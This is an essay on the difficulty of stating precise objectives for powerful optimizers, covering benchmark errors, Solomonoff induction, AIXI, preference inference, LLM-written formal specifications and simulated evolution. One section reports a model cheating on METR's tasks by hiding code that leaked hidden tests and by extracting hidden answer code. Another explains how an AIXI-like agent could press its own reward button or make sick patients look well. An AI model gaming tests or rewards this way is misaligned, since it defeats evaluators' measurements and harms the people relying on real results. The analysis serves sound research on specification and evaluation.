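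The 2024 estimate came from a random sample, which should have made it reliable, but the later figure is about eight times as high. Part of the difference may come from problems added after the first estimate, but most likely the second reviewers missed most of the errors. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and a reviewer who reads a solution without redoing it can easily make the same mistake as its writer. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that after the corrections every model scored higher, while the rankings stayed similar.

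All these tests were precise questions, even with their faults. If Epoch AI had given Finney's machine a problem whose stored answer was wrong and asked for any answer that passed the check, the machine would have returned that wrong answer.

### What a strong solver does with a loose test

A strong solver may find the gap in a loose test before it finds a real solution, even if a weak solver might never find the gap. In June 2026 METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time.

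METR (2026) detected more cheating in one model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, to get a better result instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

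METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement, and other evidence led it to believe that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art. The estimates differ so much partly because the set contains few long tasks. According to the technology news site The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, so a few disputed attempts can change the result a lot.

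All three calculations used the same work by the model and differed only in how METR treated the attempts it had identified as cheating, which the tests alone couldn't settle. The definition of cheating also depends on what each task allows. Reading the expected answer in a hidden file is cheating in an exam, but it would be good work from an employee asked to find out what the file contained. METR adds that the wording of the instructions may affect how often models cheat.

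### Repairing a test

One could reply that these cases turned out fairly well. People found the faults, Epoch AI corrected most of its faulty problems, and METR could stop counting exploits as successes once it had seen them. OpenAI also argues that better models make faults easier to find, because they can inspect far more tests and attempts than people can. If a specification can fail and be repaired enough times, it may not matter much that the first version was wrong.

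This is a good reply if failures do little harm and somebody notices them. Rittel and Webber thought planners can't count on either condition, and called every solution to a wicked problem a "one-shot operation". A city can't build a freeway just to see how it works, and the effects of an experimental curriculum follow pupils into adult life. Simon made a similar point about chess, where a player can consider any number of moves in her head but can't take back the one she makes on the board.

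A rough calculation shows how much it helps to be able to try again. Suppose that a scoring program starts with 20 omissions, that its writers have a 90% chance of finding each one independently, and that the search is thorough enough for any remaining omission to ruin the result. On average, they will miss two, so if every failure reveals one omission, they can expect about two failures before they get what they want. If they have only one attempt, it succeeds with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%. A 99% chance of finding each omission would raise that to 82%, which is still risky if the attempt matters a lot.

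Whether an attempt counts as the only one depends partly on who is affected. In June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch because its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, tried to convert a number that was too large for the space available. The inquiry board found that the specification for the guidance system hadn't included the new rocket's trajectory, and that ground tests could have exposed the fault. The engineers corrected it and Ariane 5 flew for another 27 years, but the four research satellites on board the first rocket were lost.

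Delay can also make repair less useful. With the drug diethylstilbestrol, about three decades passed before doctors knew there was anything to repair. Repair is no help if the damage is permanent, everyone bears it, and no smaller trial would have revealed the mistake. A plan for the next thousand years might meet all three conditions, but most freeways don't, since other cities can learn from them.

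Unlimited computing could let the owner make many of her mistakes in simulation. She could build a freeway in a model of the city, look at the results, correct her scoring program and search again as often as she liked before anyone poured concrete. Rittel and Webber described an ideal planning system that would simulate plans and correct errors in this way, but they called it unattainable because of weak theories, too little intelligence and conflicting objectives, among other things. The machine could make up for much of the missing intelligence, but people would still have to supply a good model and choose between the objectives. They would also have to know where to look for harms in the simulated city, because a harm that nobody checked for would go uncorrected no matter how many times they repeated the process.

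## Letting earlier answers and data fill in the question

An owner who corrects her scoring program after each simulated freeway uses one answer to write the next question. In *Asking Precise Questions*, Christiano hoped that people with unlimited access to his box could work up to more complicated questions this way.

One participant in the discussion expected this to lead to a tipping point. The commenter said that people didn't formulate their first precise questions until the twentieth century, but that at some point the range of things they can describe precisely "can be extended merely by answering precise questions". That date seems much too late, since Euclid's readers could ask for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The commenter called the tipping point a hunch and didn't explain how the extension would work.

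### How one answer could help to state the next question

The history of temperature gives some idea of how earlier answers can fill in a question. In the early seventeenth century people could feel that one thing was hotter than another but couldn't say by how much. They built glass tubes in which a liquid moved as it warmed or cooled, and used them to find out which events always bring the liquid to the same mark. Melting ice and boiling water nearly do, and that answer supplied two fixed points for a numbered scale. With a scale, people could ask how the volume of a gas depends on its temperature. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used a theory of heat engines to define a temperature that doesn't depend on any particular liquid, which nobody could have done at the start.

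The doctor who wants a cancer drug could do something similar with "tumour cell". She marks each of 200 simulated cells as a tumour cell or not. Many short programs will fit all her marks, and she can't tell which of them matches what she means. So she asks the machine for a simulated cell on which those programs split as evenly as possible, marks it, and asks again. Each mark can rule out half of the remaining programs. In the best case, about 1,000 marks leave only one of the programs up to 1,000 bits long. At ten seconds per mark, that takes her less than three hours. She can then use the remaining program in her next scoring program.

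She probably won't get the best case. Some programs differ only on very rare cells, so a mark may rule out only a few programs. The cells that split the programs evenly may also be too strange for any pathologist to have an opinion about.

The doctor's marks matter as much as the machine's answers here. A chain of answers, like a single answer, contains at most the information people put in, plus a constant. Her 1,000 marks add at most 1,000 bits of new information about what she means.

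So "merely" seems right for mathematics, where a few axioms already imply a great deal, but wrong for most practical problems, where people and instruments have to keep supplying information. Earlier answers can still make each piece of information more useful. For example, they can show the doctor which cells the programs disagree on. If the doctor marked cells at random, most would be ordinary ones on which all the programs already agreed.

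### Answers that people can't read, and ends they haven't chosen

Several participants in the discussion of Christiano's post doubted that early answers would help much. The worry about a formal proof that nobody can follow applies here, because people can't build on an idea they don't understand. Another commenter raised the same problem when somebody suggested asking for the shortest program that does three difficult tasks. The commenter said a fourth task might need only a few changed bits, but the code would be so obscure that nobody would know which bits to change.

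This objection is weaker when people can use an answer without reading it. The doctor never has to understand her program for "tumour cell", as long as its results keep matching her own judgment. However, any hidden mistake in the program carries over into every later question that uses it. Suppose ten definitions each depend on the one before, each step has an independent 5% chance of introducing an error, and any error spoils the result. The tenth definition then has a 0.95^10, or about 60%, chance of being right.

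The participants also discussed METEOR, a real attempt to make the vague word "translate" precise. The program scores a machine translation by comparing its words with those of a human translation. One participant defended it as an imperfect but reasonable match for what people mean by the word. Another had asked about the sentence "This sentence would be difficult to translate into Japanese", which stops making sense once it is in Japanese. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had the same problem with a sentence in one of his books about being hard to translate into French. The French edition replaced it with a French sentence about being hard to translate into English. METEOR would penalize this clever solution if the human translation used for comparison were literal. METEOR is good enough to compare two ordinary translation systems, but a search through all possible translations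 would be a much harder test.

The commenters who doubted that anyone could describe the physical systems of synthetic biology well enough have a point about the first questions, but they are less clearly right about much later ones, since the machine could help design better instruments. One commenter imagined a box that does in a minute what people would do in a million years. The only limit on what people could achieve with it would be what they expect from a million years of progress, which the commenter took to be "pretty much everything".

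Another participant agreed that the box would do many useful things but denied that these would save the world. In this participant's view, better technology also makes it easier to ruin the future permanently, so faster progress may even be bad.

The two sides partly disagree about what progress consists of. In the last thousand years, people learned to build much better ships, and most came to believe that slavery is wrong. The box could clearly have helped with the ships. It is hard to think of a precise question someone could have asked in the year 1000 that would have led to the change in views on slavery, though precise answers about history and psychology might have made some slave-owners reconsider.

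### Predicting the next symbol

One commenter thought people were much more likely to get a powerful forecaster than Christiano's box. A forecaster takes a stream of symbols and predicts the next one. Its owner can supply data on the subject she cares about instead of writing a scoring program for it.

In the 1960s the American researcher Ray Solomonoff described an ideal forecaster, now called *Solomonoff induction*. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. Let x be the string of zeros and ones observed so far, and let ℓ(p) be the length of program p in bits. The total weight of the programs that fit x is

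M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p),

where the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x. (The programs come from a language in which no complete program is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum from exceeding 1.) The probability that the next symbol is 0 is M(x0) / M(x), the share of the weight that belongs to programs whose output continues with 0.

Suppose the data are 01010101 and, to keep the sum short, that only three programs fit:

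| Program's output | Length | Weight | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 repeated forever | 10 bits | 32/32,768 | 0 |
| 01 four times, then only ones | 13 bits | 4/32,768 | 1 |
| 01 four times, then 1, then only zeros | 15 bits | 1/32,768 | 1 |

The probability of a 0 is 32/37, or about 86%. If a 0 comes next, the second and third programs no longer fit, and the first gets all the weight. In the full version, infinitely many programs always remain, but most are long and have very little weight.

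The method learns quickly if the data have a short description. Suppose a 1,000-bit program produces the true sequence. That program always fits the data, so M(x) never falls below 2^−1,000. But M(x) is at most the product of the probabilities the method gave to the symbols that came, and that product falls by more than half each time the true symbol gets a probability below one half. So this happens fewer than 1,000 times, even if the sequence goes on forever.

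Exact Solomonoff induction needs a hypercomputer, because no ordinary program can always determine whether a candidate program will ever print another symbol. With unlimited computing, somebody could instead run every program up to a billion bits long and stop each one after a fixed number of steps.

A forecaster like this would probably pass the Turing test that Hal Finney set for his genie's machine. Its owner would give it a vast number of written conversations and have it continue a new one, without defining a good reply. Language models, which get much of their ability from learning to predict text, already hold conversations that many people can't tell from a human's. They are probably the best example of data filling in a question that nobody knew how to write.

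The owner still gets an answer to a question about text. If she starts a document with "The cure for Alzheimer's disease is", the best forecast is what people usually write next. Nobody knows a cure, so most such documents contain guesses, false claims or fiction.

### When prediction is cheap

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, asks how much of a practical problem would remain if anyone could have perfect forecasts. In *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2020), he compares working on such a problem to planning a drive from New York to Los Angeles. The driver doesn't plan around petrol stations because they are everywhere, but charging stations would matter a lot if the car were electric. Computing power and data are getting cheaper, so he suggests assuming that prediction, like petrol, will be easy to get, and concentrating on whatever remains hard.

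In his account, the remaining work is to reduce the real objective to a prediction problem and collect the right data. He writes that data scientists rarely find a client who needs only predictions and already has the necessary data. He bases this on experience and gives no figures, but it agrees with what Brooks wrote about clients who want software.

A medical example shows how the reduction can go wrong. Suppose a hospital has treated 200 patients with one of two drugs and recorded only which drug each patient took and whether they survived. Of the 100 patients who took drug A, 55 survived, compared with 84 of the 100 who took drug B. A perfect forecaster using these records would predict a much better chance of survival for the next patient in the file who takes B than for one who takes A.

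But the doctors had given A mostly to severe cases.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 45 of 90 survived | 3 of 10 survived |
| Mild cases | 10 of 10 survived | 81 of 90 survived |

Drug A did better in both groups. The forecast for the next file was correct, but the doctor wanted to know what would happen if she chose the drug herself. To find out, somebody has to record how ill each patient was or assign the drugs at random, because more computing can't recover a fact that the hospital never recorded.

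Marcus Hutter combined Solomonoff's forecaster with planning in an ideal agent called AIXI. At each step, AIXI receives an observation and a number called the reward. It considers every program that fits its history, weighted as before. It then takes the action with the highest average total reward up to some horizon, assuming it will keep choosing this way as new observations arrive.

For example, suppose AIXI can pull one of two levers, and two programs fit what it has seen. In both programs, the left lever gives a reward of 1. The right lever gives 0 in the 10-bit program and 5 in the 13-bit program. The shorter program has 8/9 of the weight and the longer one 1/9. With one pull remaining, AIXI pulls the left lever, because its expected reward is 1 and the right lever's is only 5/9. With ten pulls remaining, pulling only the left lever yields 10. If AIXI tries the right lever first, it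 finds out which program is correct and can use the better lever for the other nine pulls. The expected total is then 8/9 × 9 + 1/9 × 50, or about 13.6, so AIXI tries the right lever without being told to experiment.

AIXI therefore handles both prediction and planning, but its definition takes the reward as given, so someone else has to build the source of the reward. If the doctor replaces her scoring program with a button that she presses when a patient seems to have recovered, AIXI's history fits both "reward comes when a patient recovers" and "reward comes when the button is pressed". The second is correct, and the doctor can judge only by what she sees, so an agent with AIXI's abilities could earn more reward by making sick patients look well, or by pressing the button itself, than by curing anyone.

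### Working out what people want from what they do

One way to avoid writing the objective is to infer it from behaviour, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. The machine observes what a person does and looks for a reward function that would explain it. A reward function is a rule that assigns numbers to situations and actions. This might work well if people always acted in their own best interests, but they forget things, give in to temptation and make predictable mistakes, so the machine also has to work out how what they want leads to what they do.

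Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone doesn't determine a person's preferences. They describe a person by a *planner* p and a reward function R. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, which lists what the person does in every situation. p captures all of the person's rationality and irrationality. An observer who knows the policy has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) equals that policy.

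Suppose a man chooses tea over coffee and coffee over water. In the obvious reading, his reward function R gives tea 1, coffee 0 and water −1, and his planner picks the option with the highest reward. In a second reading, his reward function is −R, which gives tea −1, coffee 0 and water 1, and his planner picks the option with the lowest reward, so he wants water most but chooses it last. Both readings predict that he will choose tea, or coffee if the tea has run out, so observing more of his choices cannot distinguish them.

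A helper who accepted the first reading would bring him tea, and one who accepted the second would bring him water. If the helper can't rule out either, coffee is the safest choice, but in both readings it falls short of the man's favourite drink by 1, which is half of the largest possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a similar general result that if every reward function is possible, then whatever the helper does, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible.

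Scientists usually break such ties by preferring the simpler explanation. Solomonoff induction does this by giving shorter programs more weight, and Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov complexity in the same way. This preference doesn't help here, because adding two minus signs to a program for the first reading gives a program for the second, so their lengths differ by a few bits at most.

The observer also has to consider some very simple explanations that nobody would accept. In one, the man wants nothing and follows his policy by reflex. In another, he gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever he does, and so never makes a mistake. Both are easy to build from the policy, and no pair can be much shorter than the policy, because every pair has to determine it. These two are therefore about as short as a pair can be.

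The explanation that people would consider reasonable is probably longer. Suppose the man wants to be healthy but smokes when he is stressed. A reasonable account has to include his wish, his weakness and how strong the weakness is on different days. It is simpler to conclude that he loves smoking on stressful days. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from psychology, in which people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. An accurate planner would have to specify how large this effect is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They present the claim that reasonable explanations are longer as a conjecture with mostly qualitative support, and the proof about R and −R doesn't depend on it.

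The result depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the reasonable explanation is one bit long and all others are enormously long, but only by already knowing the reasonable explanation and building it into the language.

More data wouldn't help either, because the proof assumes the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. The man could say he likes tea, but speaking is also behaviour, and in the second reading he consistently says the opposite of what would get him what he wants.

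### How much has to be assumed

Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is no reason for despair. They hope that a few minimal assumptions about the planner and the reward would let a machine infer the rest. They point out that people constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes and often agree, so people must share some assumptions that don't come from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*.

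Such an assumption can be small. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that AI researchers often assume the probability of a choice c is proportional to exp(β × U(c)), where U(c) is how much the person expects to value c. The number β measures how rational the person is. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the person picks the best option more reliably. If tea is worth 2, coffee is worth 1 and β is 1, the man chooses tea about 73% of the time.

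Reversing the signs of both β and U leaves every probability unchanged, as in the earlier example of the man who wants water. But researchers normally require β to be zero or more, which excludes the second reading. Few people would object to this condition, since it means only that people get what they want at least as often as they would by chance.

It isn't enough for the smoker, because the model treats mistakes as random. If he smokes on nine stressful days out of ten, the model infers that he values smoking on those days. Tan and colleagues consider adding a list of known biases to the model, but undiscovered biases would still produce wrong conclusions. They also argue that people construct many preferences from reasons and values when they have to choose, in which case there may be no complete reward function to find.

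Evidence from inside the brain might help. If one part of the smoker's brain represented long-term plans and another produced cravings, an observer could see the two in conflict, which his choices alone don't show. But somebody would still have to decide that the plans count as what he wants and the cravings as the mistake. Most people would agree with that in the case of smoking, but they might not in the case of a monk who craves company and plans to live alone.

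Yudkowsky argued that a safe wish has to contain an entire human morality. That information could come from records of how people live, and the owner would have to write only the rules for interpreting them. If those rules fit on a page or two, this approach would save an enormous amount of work. Nobody has yet written an adequate set, and it is unclear whether a short one exists.

### Machines that write the specification

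Language models may offer another way to get those rules. Their training data contain huge numbers of informal requests alongside the programs and definitions people wrote in response, so a model can learn how people usually interpret such requests even if nobody has written down the principles. It can then draft a precise question in seconds, and several groups of researchers have measured how often the draft matches the intended meaning.

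*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used 189 small programming tasks in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs that a computer can check. A model had to turn an English description into a specification, made up of a condition on the inputs and a condition on the result. One task was to remove the element at position k from a list, counting positions from 0. In a list of five elements, k can be anything from 0 to 4, so a condition that stopped at 3 would exclude the last element, and one that allowed 5 would include a position that doesn't exist. The best model, OpenAI's o3, got the whole specification right in 52.3% of tasks and wrote correct code in 72.6%.

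Before the test, Ye and colleagues found some of the original descriptions too short and ambiguous, so they rewrote those by hand. The finished descriptions have a median length of 110 words, for programs with a median of nine lines. So people had done much of the specifying before any model received the task.

Mathematical statements are harder to translate in some ways, because Lean will accept a grammatical statement of the wrong theorem. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. A translation passed if Lean could process it and two language models each rated it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. A system built on GPT-5.2, with search tools and error messages from Lean, produced valid Lean for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% passed both checks. Human reviewers examined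 the 67 valid translations that failed the faithfulness check and confirmed that 54 were wrong.

One of these was about matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The textbook says that a non-empty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under multiplication and inverses. Some matrices have no inverse, and Lean's standard library defines the inverse of those as the zero matrix. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore meets the conditions in the translation, but it doesn't contain the identity. The textbook's statement relies on the unstated assumption that the matrices have inverses, which the model left out.

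Newer models do much better. Under a slightly different rule, with GPT-5.2 as the only judge, GPT-5.2 without tools passed on 20.7% of the statements, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each passed on 83.3%. Two AI reviewers examined the 54 valid translations from the newer models that GPT-5.2 had rejected, and classified only 4 as translation errors. If all the accepted translations were correct, the true rates would be around 94%. But nobody reviewed the accepted translations, the textbooks are public and may have been in the training data, and Claude Opus 5.5 helped review its own translations.

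Zhang and colleagues also ran what amounts to a small test of the tipping-point idea. "Is this valid Lean?" is a precise question, and a model can use the answer to improve its next attempt. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 valid translations, of which 45 passed the test for meaning. When it got Lean's error messages, it produced 203, of which 127 passed. Lean's answers therefore helped the model state many more theorems correctly. But the number of valid translations that failed the test also rose, from 9 to 76, because Lean can check a statement's form but not whether it matches what the textbook meant.

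### When the example is wrong

A model can also be misled by the material it works from. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 903 faulty programs that people had submitted to programming contests. They gave a model the contest's instructions and a faulty program, without mentioning the fault, and asked for a formal specification. A faithful specification should expose the fault when another program checks the code against it.

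Each of the three models produced a specification classified as faithful for about a quarter of the faulty programs. GPT-5.5's rate was 26%, but the automatic method couldn't classify another 303 of its specifications. If all of those were faithful, its rate would be about 60%. The 26% is probably too low, because people judged 15 specifications to be correct in a sample of 50 from GPT-5.5, while the automatic method had counted 7. Wang and colleagues had also switched off the models' extended reasoning.

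The faulty programs passed the check under only 33 of GPT-5.5's specifications. Of those, 27 described the faulty behaviour as if it were required. This resembles the second explanation of the tea drinker's policy, in which he gets a reward for whatever he does. Code will satisfy a specification drawn from it even when the code is wrong, so the error can be found only by checking the code against the instructions.

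Giving models feedback and another try had mixed results here. A more elaborate method with repeated repairs raised the rate across the three models from 25% to 29.5%, but GPT-5.5 did best after the first repair and then got worse. If the program is correct, a failed check suggests that the specification needs work. But a faulty program may fail the check because the specification is right, and the model has to recognize this and stop.

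These measurements support the tipping-point idea for subjects where people already agree on what the words mean. A few years ago, translating a clear textbook statement into a precise one required a trained specialist. The best models now seem to do it correctly most of the time. Once somebody has translated a definition, later statements can use it.

New definitions are a harder test, because stating more problems precisely often means defining something for the first time. *MathAtlas* (2026) notes that earlier tests of faithfulness used easier mathematics and didn't measure whether definitions matched. Researchers also need something to compare a translation with. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) warns that reference specifications written by people take a lot of effort and may contain biases or inconsistencies. Even with textbook theorems, pairs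 of human reviewers in the study by Zhang and colleagues agreed on only 76% to 91% of the translations in one sample.

The doctor can't look up "alive and well" in a textbook, but she could have several models each write a program for it and ask the machine for simulated patients on whom the programs disagree. One would probably be the patient on a ventilator whose brain has stopped working, a case she might never have thought of on her own. She would have to decide that case herself, but she could do so before the search chose a drug.

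## Evolving problem solvers without stating a goal

The doctor has to decide about the patient on the ventilator because she is choosing what to search for, but natural selection produced doctors without anyone making such a choice. For about four billion years, organisms that left more descendants became more common, and one result was an animal that can factor numbers and treat cancer, even though nobody wrote a program to score intelligence. If a computer could repeat the process, its owner might get a problem solver without stating a problem, and with unlimited computing she wouldn't have to wait for it. This is probably the best argument that computing doesn't need an objective, and members of the Extropians list thought of it as soon as they read Finney's question about the genie.

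### Replies to the genie's offer

William Kitchen answered the same evening, in October 1996. He proposed writing a group of competing programs that evolve on their own. They needn't evolve efficiently, but they mustn't get permanently stuck at one level, and they must improve more than they degenerate. If a starting population failed, he would change it and try again. Kitchen programmed only occasionally and thought he would need weeks, but he guessed a first-class programmer might need only hours.

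Later that night, Robin Hanson objected that nobody knows what such a program would look like, or how to tell when they have one. He also asked how a programmer would know which simulations produce very smart creatures, and how she would find those creatures and put them to use.

The next day John K Clark proposed copying the one world where evolution is known to have worked. He would simulate atoms, then molecules, then an ocean. People know only roughly what the early Earth was like, so he would run every possible set of starting conditions, a very large but finite number. This addresses Hanson's question about which simulation to run. Clark simply assumed that the computer would find the intelligent life "with no trouble".

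A year later Bostrom made a bolder conjecture, that a person of normal intelligence who knew the basics of a programming language could program a superintelligence after less than a week's teaching. The person would have an arbitrarily powerful computer with cameras, microphones and robot arms. Bostrom thought a suitable algorithm might fit on the back of an envelope, and that nobody had found it because it would be far too slow to be useful. He gave simulated evolution as an example.

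Damien Sullivan replied that people already have the algorithm, which is to do a lot of things, pick the one that worked best, and repeat. He added that the tricks are in how to represent ideas and how to select them. The next day, Bostrom saw that selection was a serious difficulty. The novice can't judge every evolved network by hand, so somebody must teach him to write a program that judges whether a network is intelligent. A fixed IQ test wouldn't work, because it would produce a network that could answer only those questions. So the conjecture now depended on a scoring program that neither man knew how to write.

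Finney asked for an actual first program and how many lines it would have. The nearest he could come was Tierra, Thomas Ray's simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete. He would give small organisms an advantage and stop the run when the average organism had become large, hoping that a large one could spread only by doing something smart. He expected a mess instead, with parasites living on parasites, that would take years to understand. It might even contain minds as intelligent as ours, happily exchanging fragments of program, while the owner couldn't make out where one object ended and the next began. (Leevi Marttila suggested that superintelligence might arise by accident, when the novice's own bugs spread through the machine and evolved.)

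Clark (1997), in *Genius Dogs*, then reposted a recipe he had heard second hand from the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. The programmer fills a simulated world with simple creatures that must solve problems to get food, and the better solvers leave more descendants. Drexler reportedly calculated that 10^38 instructions would be enough to simulate every brain that existed before humanity. Finney replied that brains don't become intelligent on their own. A frog gains nothing by predicting where a fly will go unless it has a tongue and there are flies to catch, so the programmer must simulate bodies and surroundings too. Clark agreed but thought the surroundings needn't match the real Earth, as long as they were "logical and complex enough to be interesting".

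By then Bostrom had doubts about the whole approach. He estimated that there were around 10^18 habitable planets, but intelligent life was known to have evolved on only one, and nobody knew how unlikely that was. He now thought a strategic game with many players would be a better place to evolve intelligence than a copy of the early Earth, though he didn't expect AI to arise that way either. The game might well be better, but the only evidence that evolution can produce intelligence comes from Earth.

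### How lucky evolution was

Fifteen years later, Bostrom examined his doubt in detail with Carl Shulman in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012). They compared the possibility that intelligence evolves on most planets that have life with the possibility that it evolves on only one in 10^1000. Either way, every evolved civilization that looks into its own past will find that evolution succeeded there, so this finding does not by itself show which possibility is true. This is an *observation selection effect*, meaning that the evidence comes only from places where somebody exists to observe it.

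Philosophers disagree about what to conclude from this. Suppose that God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You wake up in one and find that its number is ten or lower. Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, you reason as if you were a random member of the group that exists. Everyone would be in rooms one to ten if the coin landed heads, but only 1% would be if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. The *Self-Indication Assumption* adds that your existence favours hypotheses with more people in them. This makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you see the number, so the two effects cancel and the probability of heads is one half.

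Under the Self-Indication Assumption, the fact that we evolved is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. It favours that view over the alternative by a factor of about 10^1000, because that many times more planets would contain observers like us. Almost no ordinary evidence could outweigh this, and Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little observation. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the fact that we evolved favours neither view, so biologists have to look for other clues.

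One clue is that some abilities evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with an extremely primitive nervous system. Yet octopuses, crows and elephants all have good memories and use tools. The selection effect doesn't guarantee that observers will live alongside other clever animals, so getting from a simple nervous system to a crow's brain probably wasn't extraordinarily unlikely. But the worm may already have had some rare feature that all the later brains depended on.

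Timing is another clue. Suppose intelligence requires n hard steps in order, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the few planets where all of them happen in time, the chance that the last comes within the first fraction f of the habitable period is f^n. Humans appeared about 80% of the way through Earth's habitable period, if Earth stays habitable for roughly another billion years. With seven hard steps, the chance of appearing that early is 0.8^7, or about 21%. With twenty, it is about 1%. So there were probably only a few hard steps. But the formula doesn't depend on how hard each step was, so we can't use the timing to tell whether a step had odds of one in a thousand or one in 10^900.

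Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the argument from evolution without crippling it. Cost is a bigger problem for real computers. Simulating a billion years of nervous systems in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second by their estimate, while the fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10^16. (The low end looks too low. They assume 10^25 neurons, and even the cheapest neuron model they mention would bring the total to about 10^34.)

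With unlimited computing, it doesn't matter how much computation evolution takes or how rarely it produces intelligence. If intelligence evolves in one world in 10^1000, the computer's owner can run 10^1003 worlds and expect about a thousand successes, but she then has to find them. Humans didn't have to search 10^18 planets for the Earth because they evolved on it, whereas the owner is outside her simulations. She, or a program she writes, has to supply the roughly 3,300 bits of information needed to pick out one world among 10^1000.

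### What the programmer still has to choose

She therefore needs a way to recognize success. She also needs a world, a stopping rule and a way to give the result a task, and several of these are effectively objectives.

Choosing what a world rewards amounts to setting an objective. In Drexler's recipe, the programmer picks the problems that earn food, so food serves as a score. If she rewards factoring numbers, she will get creatures that factor numbers, possibly by a trick that is useless for anything else. Clark's early Earth has no such reward built in. The drawback is that its creatures acquire whatever helps them leave descendants, which is mostly not intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom cite estimates of at least 4 × 10^30 bacteria and similar cells alive today, about 10^19 insects and fewer than 10^10 people.

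A limit on the number of steps isn't an objective, but the owner can't tell from it what the run will have produced by then. Our species has existed for perhaps 300,000 years, so a copy of the Earth that stopped at a random moment in the history of life would have less than a 0.01% chance of containing humans. Finney's rule for Tierra is an objective, because it measures the average organism and compares it with a target. It's also easy to satisfy in the wrong way if some quirk of Tierra lets organisms spread while carrying a lot of useless code. The owner could avoid both problems by storing the entire history of every world and searching it afterwards, but the result would then depend entirely on her test for success.

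That test is a scoring program, but it needn't define intelligence. She could write a 600-digit number on the face of each simulated moon and have the machine look for a world where the prime factors later appear as dots on the ground. Creatures that had never needed to factor anything would have to be good at thinking in general to do this. But some of Clark's starting conditions will produce the right dots by accident. One factor takes about 1,000 bits to write, so this should happen in very roughly one world in 10^301. If intelligence turns up in only one world in 10^1000, nearly every world that passes will pass by accident. She could fix this by asking for the factors of a dozen such numbers.

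More seriously, she doesn't need anyone to factor numbers, because her machine can already do that. She wants help with problems she can't state precisely, and a test made of precise questions doesn't check for that ability. Perhaps the ability to answer precise questions and the ability to help with vague problems usually go together, as they do in people, but the only evidence for this comes from humans.

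Even if the doctor finds a creature that can help, it will have evolved its own concerns, and curing her patients won't be among them. Wolves solve problems well, but shepherds couldn't get them to guard sheep, so they bred the animals that behaved as they wanted, generation after generation, until they had sheepdogs. The doctor could likewise breed her creatures by feeding those that cure simulated patients, but she would first have to write a program that recognizes a cure, which is the specification she was hoping to avoid.

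Otherwise she has to explain what she wants. Stephen de Vries, another of those who replied to Finney, thought the evolving programs would need feedback from the real world, or people wouldn't be able to understand them. Broderick (1997), in *Vaster than Empires and More Cold*, went further. Unless the simulated environment matched ours, including the history that produced us, he expected the resulting intelligence to be dangerous by our standards, though not by its own. If these creatures were enough like people, she could speak to them as she would to a colleague and leave a lot unsaid. This is where evolution might really save her work, but only by supplying somebody who already shares most of her objective. (If that is the aim, it may be more direct to simulate particular people.)

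Finney joked that evolved AIs would stop improving at about the human level and run their own simulations to evolve something smarter, and that the inhabitants of those simulations would do the same.

### Rewarding what is new

The Extropians assumed that selection needs some standard of success. In the 2000s two computer scientists, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, tried removing that standard and rewarding only behaviour that differed from anything seen before, a method they called *novelty search*.

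In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley tested evolution without a stated goal on simulated robots in mazes. A small neural network steers each robot, using sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the goal. The program copies and alters the networks over many generations, keeping the ones with the best scores. In the ordinary version, a robot's score depends on how close to the goal it ends up. But the mazes contain dead ends that stop just short of the goal, and the correct route starts by leading away from it. A robot stuck in a dead end therefore scores better than one that has gone some way along the correct route. Researchers call such a score *deceptive*.

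In novelty search, the score is the average distance from the robot's behaviour x to the k most similar behaviours on record:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μ_i),

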